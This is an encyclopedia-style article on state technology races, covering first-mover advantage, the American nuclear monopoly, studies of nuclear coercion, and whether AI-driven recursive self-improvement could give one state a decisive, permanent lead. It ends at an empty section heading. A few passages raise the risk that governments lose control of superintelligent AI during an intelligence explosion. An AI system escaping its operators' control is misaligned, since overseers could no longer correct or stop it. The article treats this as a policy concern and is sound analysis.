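# Technology races between states: first-mover advantage, espionage and diffusion

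## The argument that a state must win a technology race

A technology race between states is a competition in which governments try to develop or use a new technology before their rivals do. They race because they expect a first-mover advantage, a benefit that a state gets only by having the technology before others. The standard example is the atomic bomb. The United States set up the Manhattan Project, its secret wartime programme to build one, partly out of fear that Germany would succeed first. Today the term mostly refers to artificial intelligence (AI), in which the United States and China lead. Many American politicians and executives treat it as obvious that their country has to win. Their argument depends on several separate claims. Someone can accept, for instance, that AI will bring military power but doubt that a lead in it would last a year.

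### What makes a race

A state racing to develop a technology that does not yet exist may not know how far off the goal is, how close its rival has come, or whether the technology will work at all. There is less uncertainty in an arms race that is only about numbers, such as the one between Britain and Germany before the First World War. Both countries already knew how to build dreadnoughts, the big-gun battleships of the day, and competed over how many each could launch. In that kind of race, a government can count the other side's weapons and order more.

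In commercial competition, the second-best phone maker can still make good profits, and its government need not care much that it isn't first. With AI, commercial competition is hard to separate from competition between states, because companies do most of the work on AI. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*, the US government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private investment in AI in the United States passed $109 billion in 2024. In *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China* (2026), Sullivan, who served under President Joe Biden, told PBS that the government is "very much in the passenger seat" on AI, whereas nuclear weapons, the space age and the internet all began in government.

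There are also contests with no finish line. The race for the atomic bomb had one, a successful test, but countries went on gaining or losing ground in their use of electricity for decades because it was a general-purpose technology, meaning one that improves many sectors. In *It's time to reckon with the geopolitics of artificial intelligence*, Frederick Kempe, who heads the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, describes AI as a similarly open-ended contest over "how societies think, work, and make decisions" and contrasts it with a race for a single superweapon. People who expect AI to cross a threshold beyond which nobody can catch the leader believe that this contest does have a finish line.

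### Measuring a lead

A lead is the distance between the most advanced state and the next, and it can be measured in time, capability or deployment. A lead in time is how many months or years pass before the second state does what the first has done. A lead in capability is how much better the leader's best system is on a given day. A lead in deployment is how much more of the technology one side has in use. These measures can give very different results, as they did in the early nuclear years. The United States tested a bomb in July 1945 and the Soviet Union in August 1949, a lead of about four years. The first Soviet device closely copied an American design, so the two countries' weapons then differed much less in kind than in number. The United States had well over a hundred, and the Soviet Union had barely begun to make them.

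Colin Kahl, a former US defence official, argues in *Foreign Affairs* that the American advantage in AI lies less in models than in compute, the chips and processing power that train and run them. By his figures, US firms control roughly 70 percent of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms around ten percent. Compute affects two of the measures, since a country needs it both to train better models and to serve their users.

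A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given date. Its weights are the numbers that make it up, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A rival who cannot get a model's weights may still train another model on its outputs, which is called distillation. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that roughly matches humans at nearly all intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. Many researchers expect the step from AGI to superintelligence to be quick, because AGI could take over AI research and so speed up its own improvement. They call this recursive self-improvement, or an intelligence explosion.

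### The security dilemma

A state with no wish to dominate others may still enter a technology race. Suppose one government, worried about another, speeds up its weapons research only to protect itself. The other government cannot be sure of that intention and sees a capability that could be used for attack as well as defence, so it speeds up its own research. The first government takes this as proof that it was right to worry. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and lead them to respond.

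AI may make the dilemma worse. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that nobody can count AI the way one counts planes or missiles, and that existing tests of what it can do are imprecise and often off target. Two governments could therefore disagree about which of them is ahead, and could even go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning. Sullivan, who dealt with Chinese officials on AI risk, told PBS that counting warheads is much easier than determining AI capability. Rendall and colleagues also argue that the mere possibility of a rival gaining world dominance through superintelligence could set off a race, and that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states "quick on the trigger" in a crisis.

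### Five premises

Advocates of racing seldom lay out their argument in full. Put in order, it has five premises:

1. A lead in the technology converts into power.
2. The lead lasts long enough for its holder to use it.
3. Rivals will race whatever we do.
4. Losing the race is worse than the risks of racing.
5. Rules at home cost the lead.

The first four premises support the conclusion that the state should race. The fifth adds that it should drop, or decline to pass, regulations that slow its developers. A person can accept the first four and reject the fifth, and so favour racing under strict safety rules. The argument needs the third premise because neither state would have to race if the rival would stop when the first state did. The fourth is a comparison that depends on, among other things, how bad a rival's victory would be, how dangerous the technology is in anyone's hands, and how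 much racing improves the odds of winning. On that last point, Rendall and colleagues observe that at most one party can win a race to AGI, and that nothing guarantees it will be the United States.

Arguments about AI usually combine the first two premises. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls this combination the "dominance doctrine". According to the doctrine, once AI systems do most of the work of AI research, human experts no longer limit the pace of progress, so a country that reaches this stage slightly ahead keeps extending its lead. It then puts its better AI to military use, for example in drone swarms, defences against nuclear missiles, or cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate. This gives it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. The paper notes that the doctrine also assumes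 that the operators of a superintelligence can keep it under control. People who think that AI may cause human extinction mostly agree with the doctrine about the speed of progress but disagree about control.

### The advocates

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations with China, put AI first among its recommendations. Its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 commissioners voted to approve, urged Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commissioners proposed multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX" rating, which marks national priority in the defence supply system, for the goods those companies need. They defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain and would "surpass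 the sharpest human minds at every task". The second part of that definition comes close to what others call superintelligence. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, gave as the reason, in an interview for Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), that everyone seems to be heading towards AGI and that it is "critical for the United States to be the first mover".

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made the case at greater length that June in the essay series *Situational Awareness*. The chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* begins "Superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage", and says that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake". These statements are the first premise and half of the fourth. For the second premise, Aschenbrenner argued that in a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months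 could be decisive", because months might separate roughly human-level systems from far superhuman ones. Aschenbrenner also expected China to be a formidable adversary once its government mobilised. In passages that Amadori and colleagues reproduce, Aschenbrenner proposed that when it became clear the United States would win, it should offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for an agreement to stop the technology spreading. Aschenbrenner did not think racing was safe, and the chapter's opening also raises the question of whether we will "avoid self-destruction along the way".

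In the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would get ahead in AI and use its lead to win over other countries. Amodei wrote that the democracies might turn their superiority into "a durable advantage" and perhaps an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Amodei's later statements are more anxious. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called it "deeply unclear" whether humanity's institutions are mature enough to wield the power that AI will bring. On 12 September 2026, Amodei said that the industry should slow development so that safety measures could catch up.

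President Donald Trump answered a day later at a golf tournament in Ireland. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and said, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins". ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that he allowed for some guardrails, but blamed "negative forces" for the warnings and said that winning would itself help to deal with the risks. In July he had already insisted that the country stay ahead of China in a technology with more long-term significance than the internet, according to IANS's *Trump says US must win AI race* (2026). The fifth premise is clearest in the administration's policy. Rendall and colleagues quote its promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning.

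Critics dispute each premise. The political scientist James Fearon challenges a central case of the first, that AI could strip a country of its nuclear deterrent, arguing that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the available countermeasures. Sullivan doubts the second, and told PBS that distillation lets Chinese labs follow an American release "pretty rapidly" with something close to it. Rendall and colleagues reject the third because China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". The physicist Max Tegmark attacks the fourth in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calling Amodei's strategy "fundamentally flawed and against US national security interests". Sullivan also denies the fifth, citing the railways, where trains ran slowly until government and industry agreed on basic rules and drivers could trust the signals and the track.

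### Two questions about the future of AI

Some of these people disagree about policy only because they expect different futures. In January 2026 Sullivan and Tal Feldman, who had built AI systems in the US government, published *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* in *Foreign Affairs* to make those expectations explicit. They first ask whether AI progress will accelerate to superintelligence or stay "bounded and jagged", meaning that it hits limits, at least for a while, and is uneven, so that a system might be superb at mathematics and poor at judgment. Their other main question is whether catching up is easy or hard. It is easy if rivals can steal weights, distil models or train good ones on older chips, and hard if the frontier depends on hardware, data, talent and institutional experience that a rival cannot copy along with the model.

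| | Catching up is hard | Catching up is easy |
|---|---|---|
| **Superintelligence** | Even a narrow lead could prove decisive and might last. Security of chips and weights comes first. | Any lead is short. Defences against AI-enabled threats matter more than containment. |
| **Bounded and uneven AI** | A long innovation race with lower stakes. Steady research spending and wide use both count. | A contest over whose systems spread, as with 5G mobile networks. |

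The rows bear on the first premise of the argument for racing and the columns on the second. Sullivan and Feldman add a third question, corresponding to the third premise, about whether China is racing for the frontier or putting its effort into using AI widely and copying American advances later. That doubles the four boxes to eight "worlds". They say Washington might have to consider a new Manhattan Project in only one of these, where superintelligence is possible, catching up is hard and China is racing at full speed. The Commission's recommendation fits that world. Sullivan told PBS that the heads of major American AI labs would say we are living in it, but he also called easy catch-up "totally credible".

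The scheme does not neatly separate worlds where a state should race from those where it should not. If superintelligence is possible and easy to copy, and China is racing, Sullivan and Feldman still favour racing "defensively", because falling behind even briefly would leave the United States vulnerable. If catching up is hard and China is holding back, they expect an American breakthrough to end China's restraint "overnight". The third premise, as advocates usually state it, leaves out that a rival's decision to race depends partly on what the leader does. Sullivan and Feldman advise officials to choose the world they think most likely, test each policy against it, and then check how much damage the policy would do if they chose wrongly.

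## How a lead becomes political or military power

Business scholars were arguing about first-mover advantage long before the term reached debates about AI. Montgomery and Lieberman (1988), in *First Movers Advantages*, reviewed research on companies that entered a market first and described three sources of advantage. The first is technological leadership. A company that has made a product for longer can often make it more cheaply, as Procter & Gamble did with disposable nappies, and may also hold patents. The second is control of scarce resources, such as the best shop sites or the supply of a raw material. The third is switching costs, which make customers reluctant to leave a product they have learned to use.

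The evidence that companies do better by entering a market first was weak. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*, Lieberman and Montgomery found that samples of "pioneers" were full of companies that had entered after the real first mover failed, and that researchers had largely ignored the risk of bankruptcy. It is easy to make the same mistake about states. The United States spent fifteen years and about a billion dollars on a nuclear-powered bomber that it never built, but fewer people remember that than remember the Manhattan Project, which worked.

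Only part of the business theory carries over to states. A rival government won't respect a patent on a weapon, so a leading state has to rely on secrecy and on the experience of its engineers. Control of resources matters more, because a state can forbid exports or blockade a port, whereas a company can only outbid its competitors. Switching costs affect third countries that have bought the leader's telephone networks or fighter jets, but hardly affect a rival that was never a customer. The payoff is also harder to measure than a company's profits, because a state wants to influence what other states do, and they may have several reasons for their actions.

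### Five routes from a lead to power

A lead gives a state power most directly when no other state has the weapon. The state needs enough of these weapons to change the outcome of a war, a way to deliver them, and an opponent who believes it would use them. That belief is hard to create when the weapon is so destructive that using it in a minor dispute would be absurd. The state also has to act before its rival gets the weapon, and to want something it can keep after that, such as a border or a treaty.

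A technology can also make a country richer, and a rich country can afford more of every kind of weapon. This takes longer, because firms across the economy have to adopt the technology and the government has to turn some of the extra income into military strength. It gives the country an advantage only if rivals don't grow just as fast by using the same technology. In the late 1940s, American leaders relied on their economy as well as on having built the atomic bomb first. According to *The Sandia Pioneers* (American Diplomacy, 2002), James Forrestal, the defence secretary, wrote in his diary that the country was taking "a calculated risk" and had to rely on its sea power, its productive capacity and its exclusive possession of the bomb.

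Some leads give a state control of a chokepoint, something that others need and can get almost nowhere else. Before the First World War, British companies owned most of the world's undersea telegraph cables. In August 1914, Britain cut Germany's cables, and Germany had to send messages by routes where British codebreakers could read them. A chokepoint gives power only while others cannot build or buy a substitute in time, and only if the holder can cut off its opponent without doing as much harm to its friends and its own companies. Using it also encourages everyone else to look for another supplier. The American share of AI compute may be a chokepoint today. Technical standards give a milder form of power. If a state's companies write the rules for mobile networks, they can collect royalties and keep customers, provided that enough other countries adopt those rules.

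Prestige depends on what other people believe about a lead. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, many people abroad concluded that the Soviets were overtaking the United States. Yet the United States had about 6,400 nuclear warheads at the end of that year, many times the Soviet number, by an estimate in *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002*, from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group. To turn prestige into alliances, the leading state has to convince other countries that it would use its advantage to protect them, and has to feel safe enough to promise that. The historian David Holloway argues in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that the bomb gave Americans the confidence to commit themselves to defending Western Europe in the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949.

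A lead can also grow on its own if the technology helps to make better versions of itself. For the gap to keep widening, each advance has to speed up later ones by more than the remaining problems slow them down, and the rival must be unable to use the same advances. AI that does AI research might meet these conditions, but the atomic bomb did not, because owning one helps little in designing the next. By Holloway's dates, the American lead shrank from about four years in testing an atomic bomb to three years for the full hydrogen bomb, which the United States showed it could build in November 1952.

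### What going first costs

Montgomery and Lieberman also list four advantages of coming later. Followers can use what the pioneer paid to discover. They can wait to see whether the technology works and whether anyone wants it. A change in the technology may give them a new chance to enter the market, and the pioneer may respond slowly because it has invested so much in its existing methods.

The Manhattan Project built plants for several methods of producing bomb material at once, because nobody knew which would succeed. Soviet scientists, with help from spies, could avoid some of that expense, and after Hiroshima they did not have to persuade anyone that a bomb was possible. Holloway describes the Soviet effort as small before August 1945. On 20 August, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree that turned it into a crash programme.

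A new technology can give rivals a chance to catch up, as it did in the naval race before the First World War. When Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906, the ship made Britain's large fleet of older battleships much less valuable, so Germany could compete from closer to an even start. Britain later built the first true aircraft carriers, but the United States and Japan made better use of them.

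### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–1949

If being the only state with a weapon is enough to give that state power over its rivals, the United States should have had such power during the four years when it alone had the atomic bomb.

The arsenal was small, and its size was secret. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary released official figures for the early Cold War only in 1993, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013). The table shows the Department of Energy's figures (1993) beside the NRDC's higher estimates.

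| Year | Department of Energy | NRDC |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

The United States built more than half of its 1949 nuclear stockpile in that year alone, the last year of its monopoly. Department of Energy figures show that it built 123 weapons in 1949, compared with four in 1947.

The Air Force would have had trouble using even these bombs. The political scientist Paul Avey reports in *The Soviet Union versus the United States* that from 1946 until mid-1948 only about 30 to 35 bombers could carry atomic bombs. They belonged to a single group in Roswell, New Mexico, and could reach Soviet targets only from bases abroad. In 1948 a team of 39 people needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb. When General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command late that year, he ordered a simulated attack, and no crew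 hit the target. Half of the bombs would have landed more than 10,100 feet (about three kilometres) away, too far for a Hiroshima-sized bomb to be effective.

The Soviet army had an estimated 175 divisions, while the British reckoned in March 1949 that Western forces could muster about ten in Europe. American officials thought the Soviet Union could overrun the continent in about six months. According to Holloway, a committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported in May 1949 that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. American planners expected to retreat, bomb Soviet cities and industry, and then mobilise enough men and factories to retake Europe on the ground, much as the Allies had done in 1944 and 1945.

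Stalin made few concessions in these years, and the American nuclear monopoly did not get Soviet troops out of Eastern Europe. American officials had hoped that the bomb would make the Soviet Union more willing to compromise, but the Soviets took a tough position at the foreign ministers' meeting in London in September 1945. Holloway argues that Stalin feared the United States would use the bomb to put pressure on him, and thought that giving way would invite more pressure. Stalin called his policy "tenacity and steadfastness".

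The evidence that the American nuclear monopoly had an effect is stronger if one counts what the Soviet Union refrained from doing. On 16 August 1945 Stalin pressed President Truman for an occupation zone in Japan. Truman refused, and eleven days later the Soviet military forbade its ships and planes to go near Hokkaido, the northernmost main island. Soviet troops who had overstayed an agreed deadline in Iran left by May 1946. That year the Soviet Union also dropped its demand for a share in controlling the Turkish Straits after Turkey, with American and British support, rejected it. Avey thinks the monopoly explains part of this caution, but it is hard to say how large a part. Stalin had less at stake in these places than in Poland or Germany, and the Soviet Union had good reason to avoid any war after losing more than twenty million people in the last one.

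The Berlin blockade is also hard to interpret. On 24 June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the land routes between Berlin and the western zones of Germany. It did so without waiting for its own bomb, so the American nuclear monopoly failed to prevent a direct challenge. In July Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe as a signal, though according to Holloway the Air Force had not modified them to carry atomic bombs. The United States and Britain supplied the city by air, and the Soviet Union lifted the blockade in May 1949, three months before its first nuclear test.

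The airlift had made the blockade pointless, so the bomb isn't needed to explain why it ended. But Soviet forces could have seized West Berlin or shot down the transport planes, and they did neither. Avey attributes this restraint partly to fear that a war would turn nuclear, but admits that there is "little direct evidence" that Soviet leaders considered an American nuclear response when making decisions about Berlin. Some American officials nevertheless became convinced that sending the bombers had worked.

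### Threats by nuclear states

Deterrence means using a threat to stop an opponent from doing something, while compellence means using one to make an opponent do something, such as withdraw its troops. The American nuclear monopoly may have deterred the Soviet Union to some extent, but it is hard to find anything it compelled the Soviet Union to do. *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (Ruiz and Preble, 2026) argues that advocates of nuclear superiority confuse the two, and expect weapons designed to prevent a catastrophe to extract political concessions as well.

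Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann tested compellence on a much larger set of cases, first in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013) and then more fully in the book chapter *Standoffs*. Their data cover 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which one or more states demanded that another change something and threatened force if it did not. Some demands came from several states together, so the data contain 242 pairs of challenger and target. The challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of these pairs. Sechser and Fuhrmann counted a threat as a success only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force.

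Nuclear-armed challengers succeeded 20 percent of the time, and non-nuclear challengers 32 percent. When only the challenger had nuclear weapons, the success rate was 16 percent, compared with 33 percent in all other cases. Sechser and Fuhrmann then controlled for factors including conventional military power, the stakes, past conflict and shows of force. The predicted chance of success was 29 percent for a nuclear challenger and 41 percent for a non-nuclear one, but the difference was not statistically significant. There is therefore no evidence here that nuclear weapons help challengers, and not enough to establish that they hurt. The result was similar when the researchers used the number of warheads, and when they relaxed the definition of success to allow partial compliance and fighting with fewer than 100 deaths.

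They explain this by what states usually demand: territory, the release of hostages or a change of policy. A nuclear weapon cannot rescue a hostage, and it may destroy the territory in dispute. A state whose survival is not at stake would also suffer severe diplomatic damage from using one, so its opponent has good reason to doubt the threat. Iran refused American demands to release the embassy hostages it took in 1979, although it had no nuclear weapons and the United States had thousands.

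These figures are not direct evidence about the monopoly of 1945 to 1949. Sechser and Fuhrmann's lists of threats by nuclear-armed states contain no American threat before 1961, and they leave out demands between states already at war, such as American demands on Japan in 1945. The 16 percent comes from other confrontations, such as Britain's with Egypt over the Suez Canal in 1956.

*Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Kroenig, 2013), published in the same issue of the journal *International Organization*, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Kroenig examined 20 crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons, which gave 52 pairings of states. He controlled for conventional forces, the stakes, and whether a state could still retaliate after a nuclear attack, and found that the side with more nuclear weapons was significantly more likely to win.

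Kroenig's theory treats a nuclear crisis as a contest in taking risks. Each side lets the danger of war grow until one backs down, and the side that would suffer less in a war can tolerate more danger. Suppose a state would gain 10 by winning, gain nothing by backing down, and lose 90 in a nuclear war. It should hold out while the chance of war is below 10 percent. If a larger arsenal would reduce its loss to 40, perhaps by destroying enemy weapons before launch, it can hold out until the chance reaches 20 percent and outlast an opponent that stops at 10 percent.

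The same arithmetic shows why many scholars doubt the theory. If both states would lose nearly everything, say 88 and 90, their limits are 10.2 and 10 percent, so superiority gives almost no advantage. In an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on Kroenig's later work, Charles Glaser, a scholar of nuclear strategy, argued that Kroenig had not overcome this long-standing objection.

### Why the two studies disagree

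Kroenig's main test compares nuclear-armed states to see whether having more nuclear weapons helps. Sechser and Fuhrmann also compare states that have nuclear weapons with states that do not. This difference could at most partly reconcile their findings, because Sechser and Fuhrmann looked for an effect of superiority and found none, while Kroenig wrote on the political science blog Duck of Minerva that the advantage appears in a sample of all states too.

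The researchers also counted different events. Kroenig used the International Crisis Behavior data, a standard list of international crises. Sechser and Fuhrmann object that about 85 percent of its observations contain no coercive threat. In their example, Belgian paratroopers flew into the Congo in American aircraft in 1964 to rescue hostages from rebels. The data list this as an American victory and a defeat for the Soviet Union, which had publicly denounced the rescue. It therefore counts as one nuclear state beating another, although the United States had demanded nothing from the Soviet Union. The data also mix successful threats with military victories. Some studies count the 1991 Gulf War as an American success, though the threat had failed and the United States and its allies had to fight to get Iraq out of Kuwait. Kroenig replied that scholars have long used and accepted the data.

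Kroenig's result also did not hold up when Higgins and colleagues, in *Survivability Not Superiority*, reanalysed it using other reasonable ways of coding the cases and building the statistical model. They found insufficient evidence of any link between superiority and the outcome of crises.

One problem with Sechser and Fuhrmann's comparison is that stronger states may ask for more. A post on Duck of Minerva gives a hypothetical example in which strong states demand 90 percent of whatever is in dispute, weak states demand 30 percent, and each side gets its way half the time. Their success rates are identical, but the strong states get far more. Sechser and Fuhrmann tried to address this kind of bias, and found that nuclear states were less likely than others to make demands about territory or leadership, the issues they classed as high-stakes. That finding doesn't show how much of the disputed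 issue each state demanded. In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, Kyle Beardsley wrote that ambitious or threatened states are more likely to build nuclear weapons in the first place, which could also bias the comparison.

Both studies also contain few nuclear threats. In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) counted 50 pairs with a nuclear-armed challenger in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data, and found no nuclear signalling in 44 of them. Only 17 percent of Kroenig's cases contained a nuclear threat meant to compel. They identified just ten such threats since 1945, and judged that three had plausibly succeeded: the American threats against Japan in 1945 and over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and the second of two Soviet threats against China in 1969. The success over Cuba was qualified, since the United States made concessions too. They class the Berlin blockade as a case of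 deterrence. With so few cases, a different decision about one or two of them can change the result.

Downes and Glaser think that a large nuclear advantage should count for more when the target did not expect the threat. When both sides know about the weapons in advance, states that would give in to a nuclear threat usually avoid the crisis. The states that remain are determined, so the nuclear balance no longer predicts who will win. A surprised target has not allowed for the threat. Their main example is Japan in August 1945, although the Soviet Union entered the war against Japan in the same week and historians still dispute which event mattered more. A first mover can surprise an opponent with a new weapon only until its existence becomes known. After Hiroshima, Stalin knew what the Americans had and could take it into account when deciding where to challenge them.

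## Decisive advantage: could one state's lead become permanent?

The United States was the only nuclear power for four years and still could not get Soviet troops out of Eastern Europe. People who think that a race to superintelligence will have a winner expect that winner to gain a much larger advantage than the nuclear monopoly gave. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable [one] to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, *Against racing to AGI*, 2025).

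A state can be much stronger than its rivals and still lack a decisive advantage. Ordinary military superiority wins most wars, but weaker states can band together or make victory not worth the losses. A state with a first-strike capability could destroy an opponent's nuclear weapons before the opponent could launch them. That would remove the main obstacle to dominating that opponent, but the attacker would still have to defeat or govern the country and deal with every other nuclear power. Economic dominance may not be enough either. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with America's, but its nuclear weapons still make it quite secure against invasion, as James Fearon points out in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND.

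*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes a similar distinction. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its adversaries in most matters while their nuclear deterrents still worked. With a "strategic monopoly", it would upend the nuclear balance and could do as it liked with its rivals. Only the monopoly meets Bostrom's definition of a decisive advantage. A state could have such an advantage and decline to use it. Bostrom calls a world in which somebody has used one a "singleton". He defines this, as quoted by Amadori and colleagues, as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy.

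### From faster research to domination

The argument that superintelligence would give a state this advantage starts with AI that does AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of a system working around the clock, each doing world-class research at 100 times human pace. They call this process an "intelligence recursion". Even if it sped up progress only tenfold overall, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

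At that speed, a state that started three months before its rival would make thirty months' worth of ordinary progress while the rival made three months' worth. In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner applies the same reasoning to weapons and imagines the military progress of the twentieth century happening in less than ten years. His example is the Gulf War of 1991, in which the American-led coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. By his figures, the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had at least 20,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive.

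The new weapons would then have to overcome nuclear deterrence. Aschenbrenner suggests that better sensors could find the quietest submarines, that millions of mouse-sized drones could sabotage an enemy's nuclear forces from inside its territory, and that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Hendrycks and colleagues list similar possibilities, as well as a "fog of war machine" that would confuse an enemy with elaborate deceptions.

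Finally, the leader has to stay ahead. The gap might keep growing by itself. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a first-mover advantage might last "for years—or indefinitely". The leader could also use its new power to shut down everyone else's AI programmes. Unlike Aschenbrenner, Hendrycks and colleagues think no state should try to win this contest, partly because rivals would sabotage the attempt.

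### How much AI speeds up AI research

Much of the public evidence on the first step comes from Anthropic, which describes its own products. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025. In October, Infobae reported that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to a securities filing.

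Code is a poor measure of progress, because people use more of it when it takes less effort to write. In a July entry in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa of METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, used the eightfold figure to estimate productivity instead. Under standard economic assumptions, he argued, it implies that coding agents alone make individual Anthropic researchers more than twice as productive.

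Anthropic has also tested the research judgement of its model Claude by comparing the next step Claude proposed at difficult moments in real research sessions with the one the human researcher chose. Claude matched the human's judgement 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In September, the company said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic's own post put the share in February at under 1 percent. It said that the estimates rest on ratings by Anthropic's models and that humans still supervise the work.

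Evidence from outside the company supports the same conclusion but is also imprecise. METR (2026) asked technical workers how much AI tools had changed the value of their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. The median reported speed-up was threefold, but a person can do a task faster without producing something worth more. People may also misjudge their own productivity. A controlled experiment would avoid that problem, but METR (2026) has had trouble running one. It pays developers $50 an hour to do tasks of their own choosing, some of them without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, so METR's measured speed-up is probably too low.

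Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress had accelerated on three of four measures of AI capability. It attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Acceleration from a new method like this need not mean that AI had begun to speed up its own development.

Together, these figures suggest that by mid-2026 AI was making individual researchers perhaps two or three times faster. In Hendrycks and colleagues' example, the whole field moves ten times faster. That is harder to achieve, because a researcher who writes code in half the time may still have to wait for chips to run an experiment. Anthropic wrote in June that AI that can design and build its own successor had not arrived and was not inevitable. But the rise in the share of research from under 1 percent to 26 percent in about six months suggests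 that these estimates could soon be obsolete.

### Whether the gap keeps growing

AI that speeds up research does not necessarily cause an explosion, because the remaining problems may get harder. Suppose each new generation of AI doubles the speed of research, and the first takes 12 months. If each generation needs three times as much work as the one before, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows. If each needs one and a half times as much work, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven, so progress accelerates.

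The table follows the accelerating case, with a rival that does exactly the same things three months later.

| Month | Generations the leader has completed | Generations the rival has completed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 0 |
| 37 | 5 | 4 |
| 45 | 10 | 7 |
| 47 | 15 | 8 |

The leader stays three months ahead, but its lead in capability grows from one generation to seven. In the slowing case, the rival would never be more than one generation behind. Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of months could be decisive therefore depends on how quickly research problems get harder, which nobody has measured well for the case where AI does most of the research.

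The acceleration also has to end, since no laboratory can fit an unlimited number of generations into four years. When the leader runs short of chips, electricity or ideas, the rival reaches the same level three months later unless something stops it. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, think the acceleration will end early. They argue that diminishing returns are normal in technology, that hardware and power will be the bottlenecks, and that competitors will soon catch up once their own systems start improving themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are less sure. They write that adding more chips and data brings diminishing returns, but that AI might also find better algorithms, and those gains might not shrink in the same way.

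### A rival one step behind

Even a large jump in capability may not be enough for a decisive advantage, because the leader's opponent will have advanced AI too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum number levels of AI capability, with today's best AI at level 1. Advocates of racing seem to imagine that at some level N, AI lets its owner dominate anyone with weaker AI, even a rival at level N − 1.

Suppose level-10 AI could defeat any military that has only today's level-1 AI. When the leader reaches level 10, a close rival will be at level 9 and will have used its AI to repair its software, hide its missiles and design its own drones. The leader might not be able to defeat that rival. Domination might take a much larger gap. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the example of a state at level 30 whose competitors are at level 15.

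The Gulf War fits this objection better than it fits Aschenbrenner's argument. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and it lost to an enemy that had already built weapons decades ahead of Iraq's and trained its soldiers to use them. Aschenbrenner's claim that "pre-superintelligence militaries would become hopelessly outclassed" is about a rival that has no superintelligence, and a close competitor would be in that position only for a short time.

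Aschenbrenner answers that in a fast intelligence explosion, this short time could be enough for the leader to strike. In the table above, the leader gains four levels on its rival in the last two months. The capability-level objection is therefore strong if progress is steady but much weaker if it is explosive. The rival might also steal the leader's model and close the gap at once.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that an intelligence explosion would make it harder for any government to keep control of its AI. A state that has lost control of its most powerful systems has no strategic advantage, however far ahead those systems are. This gives states good reason to avoid an explosion, but it doesn't show that the gap between states would stay small.

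### Factories and armies

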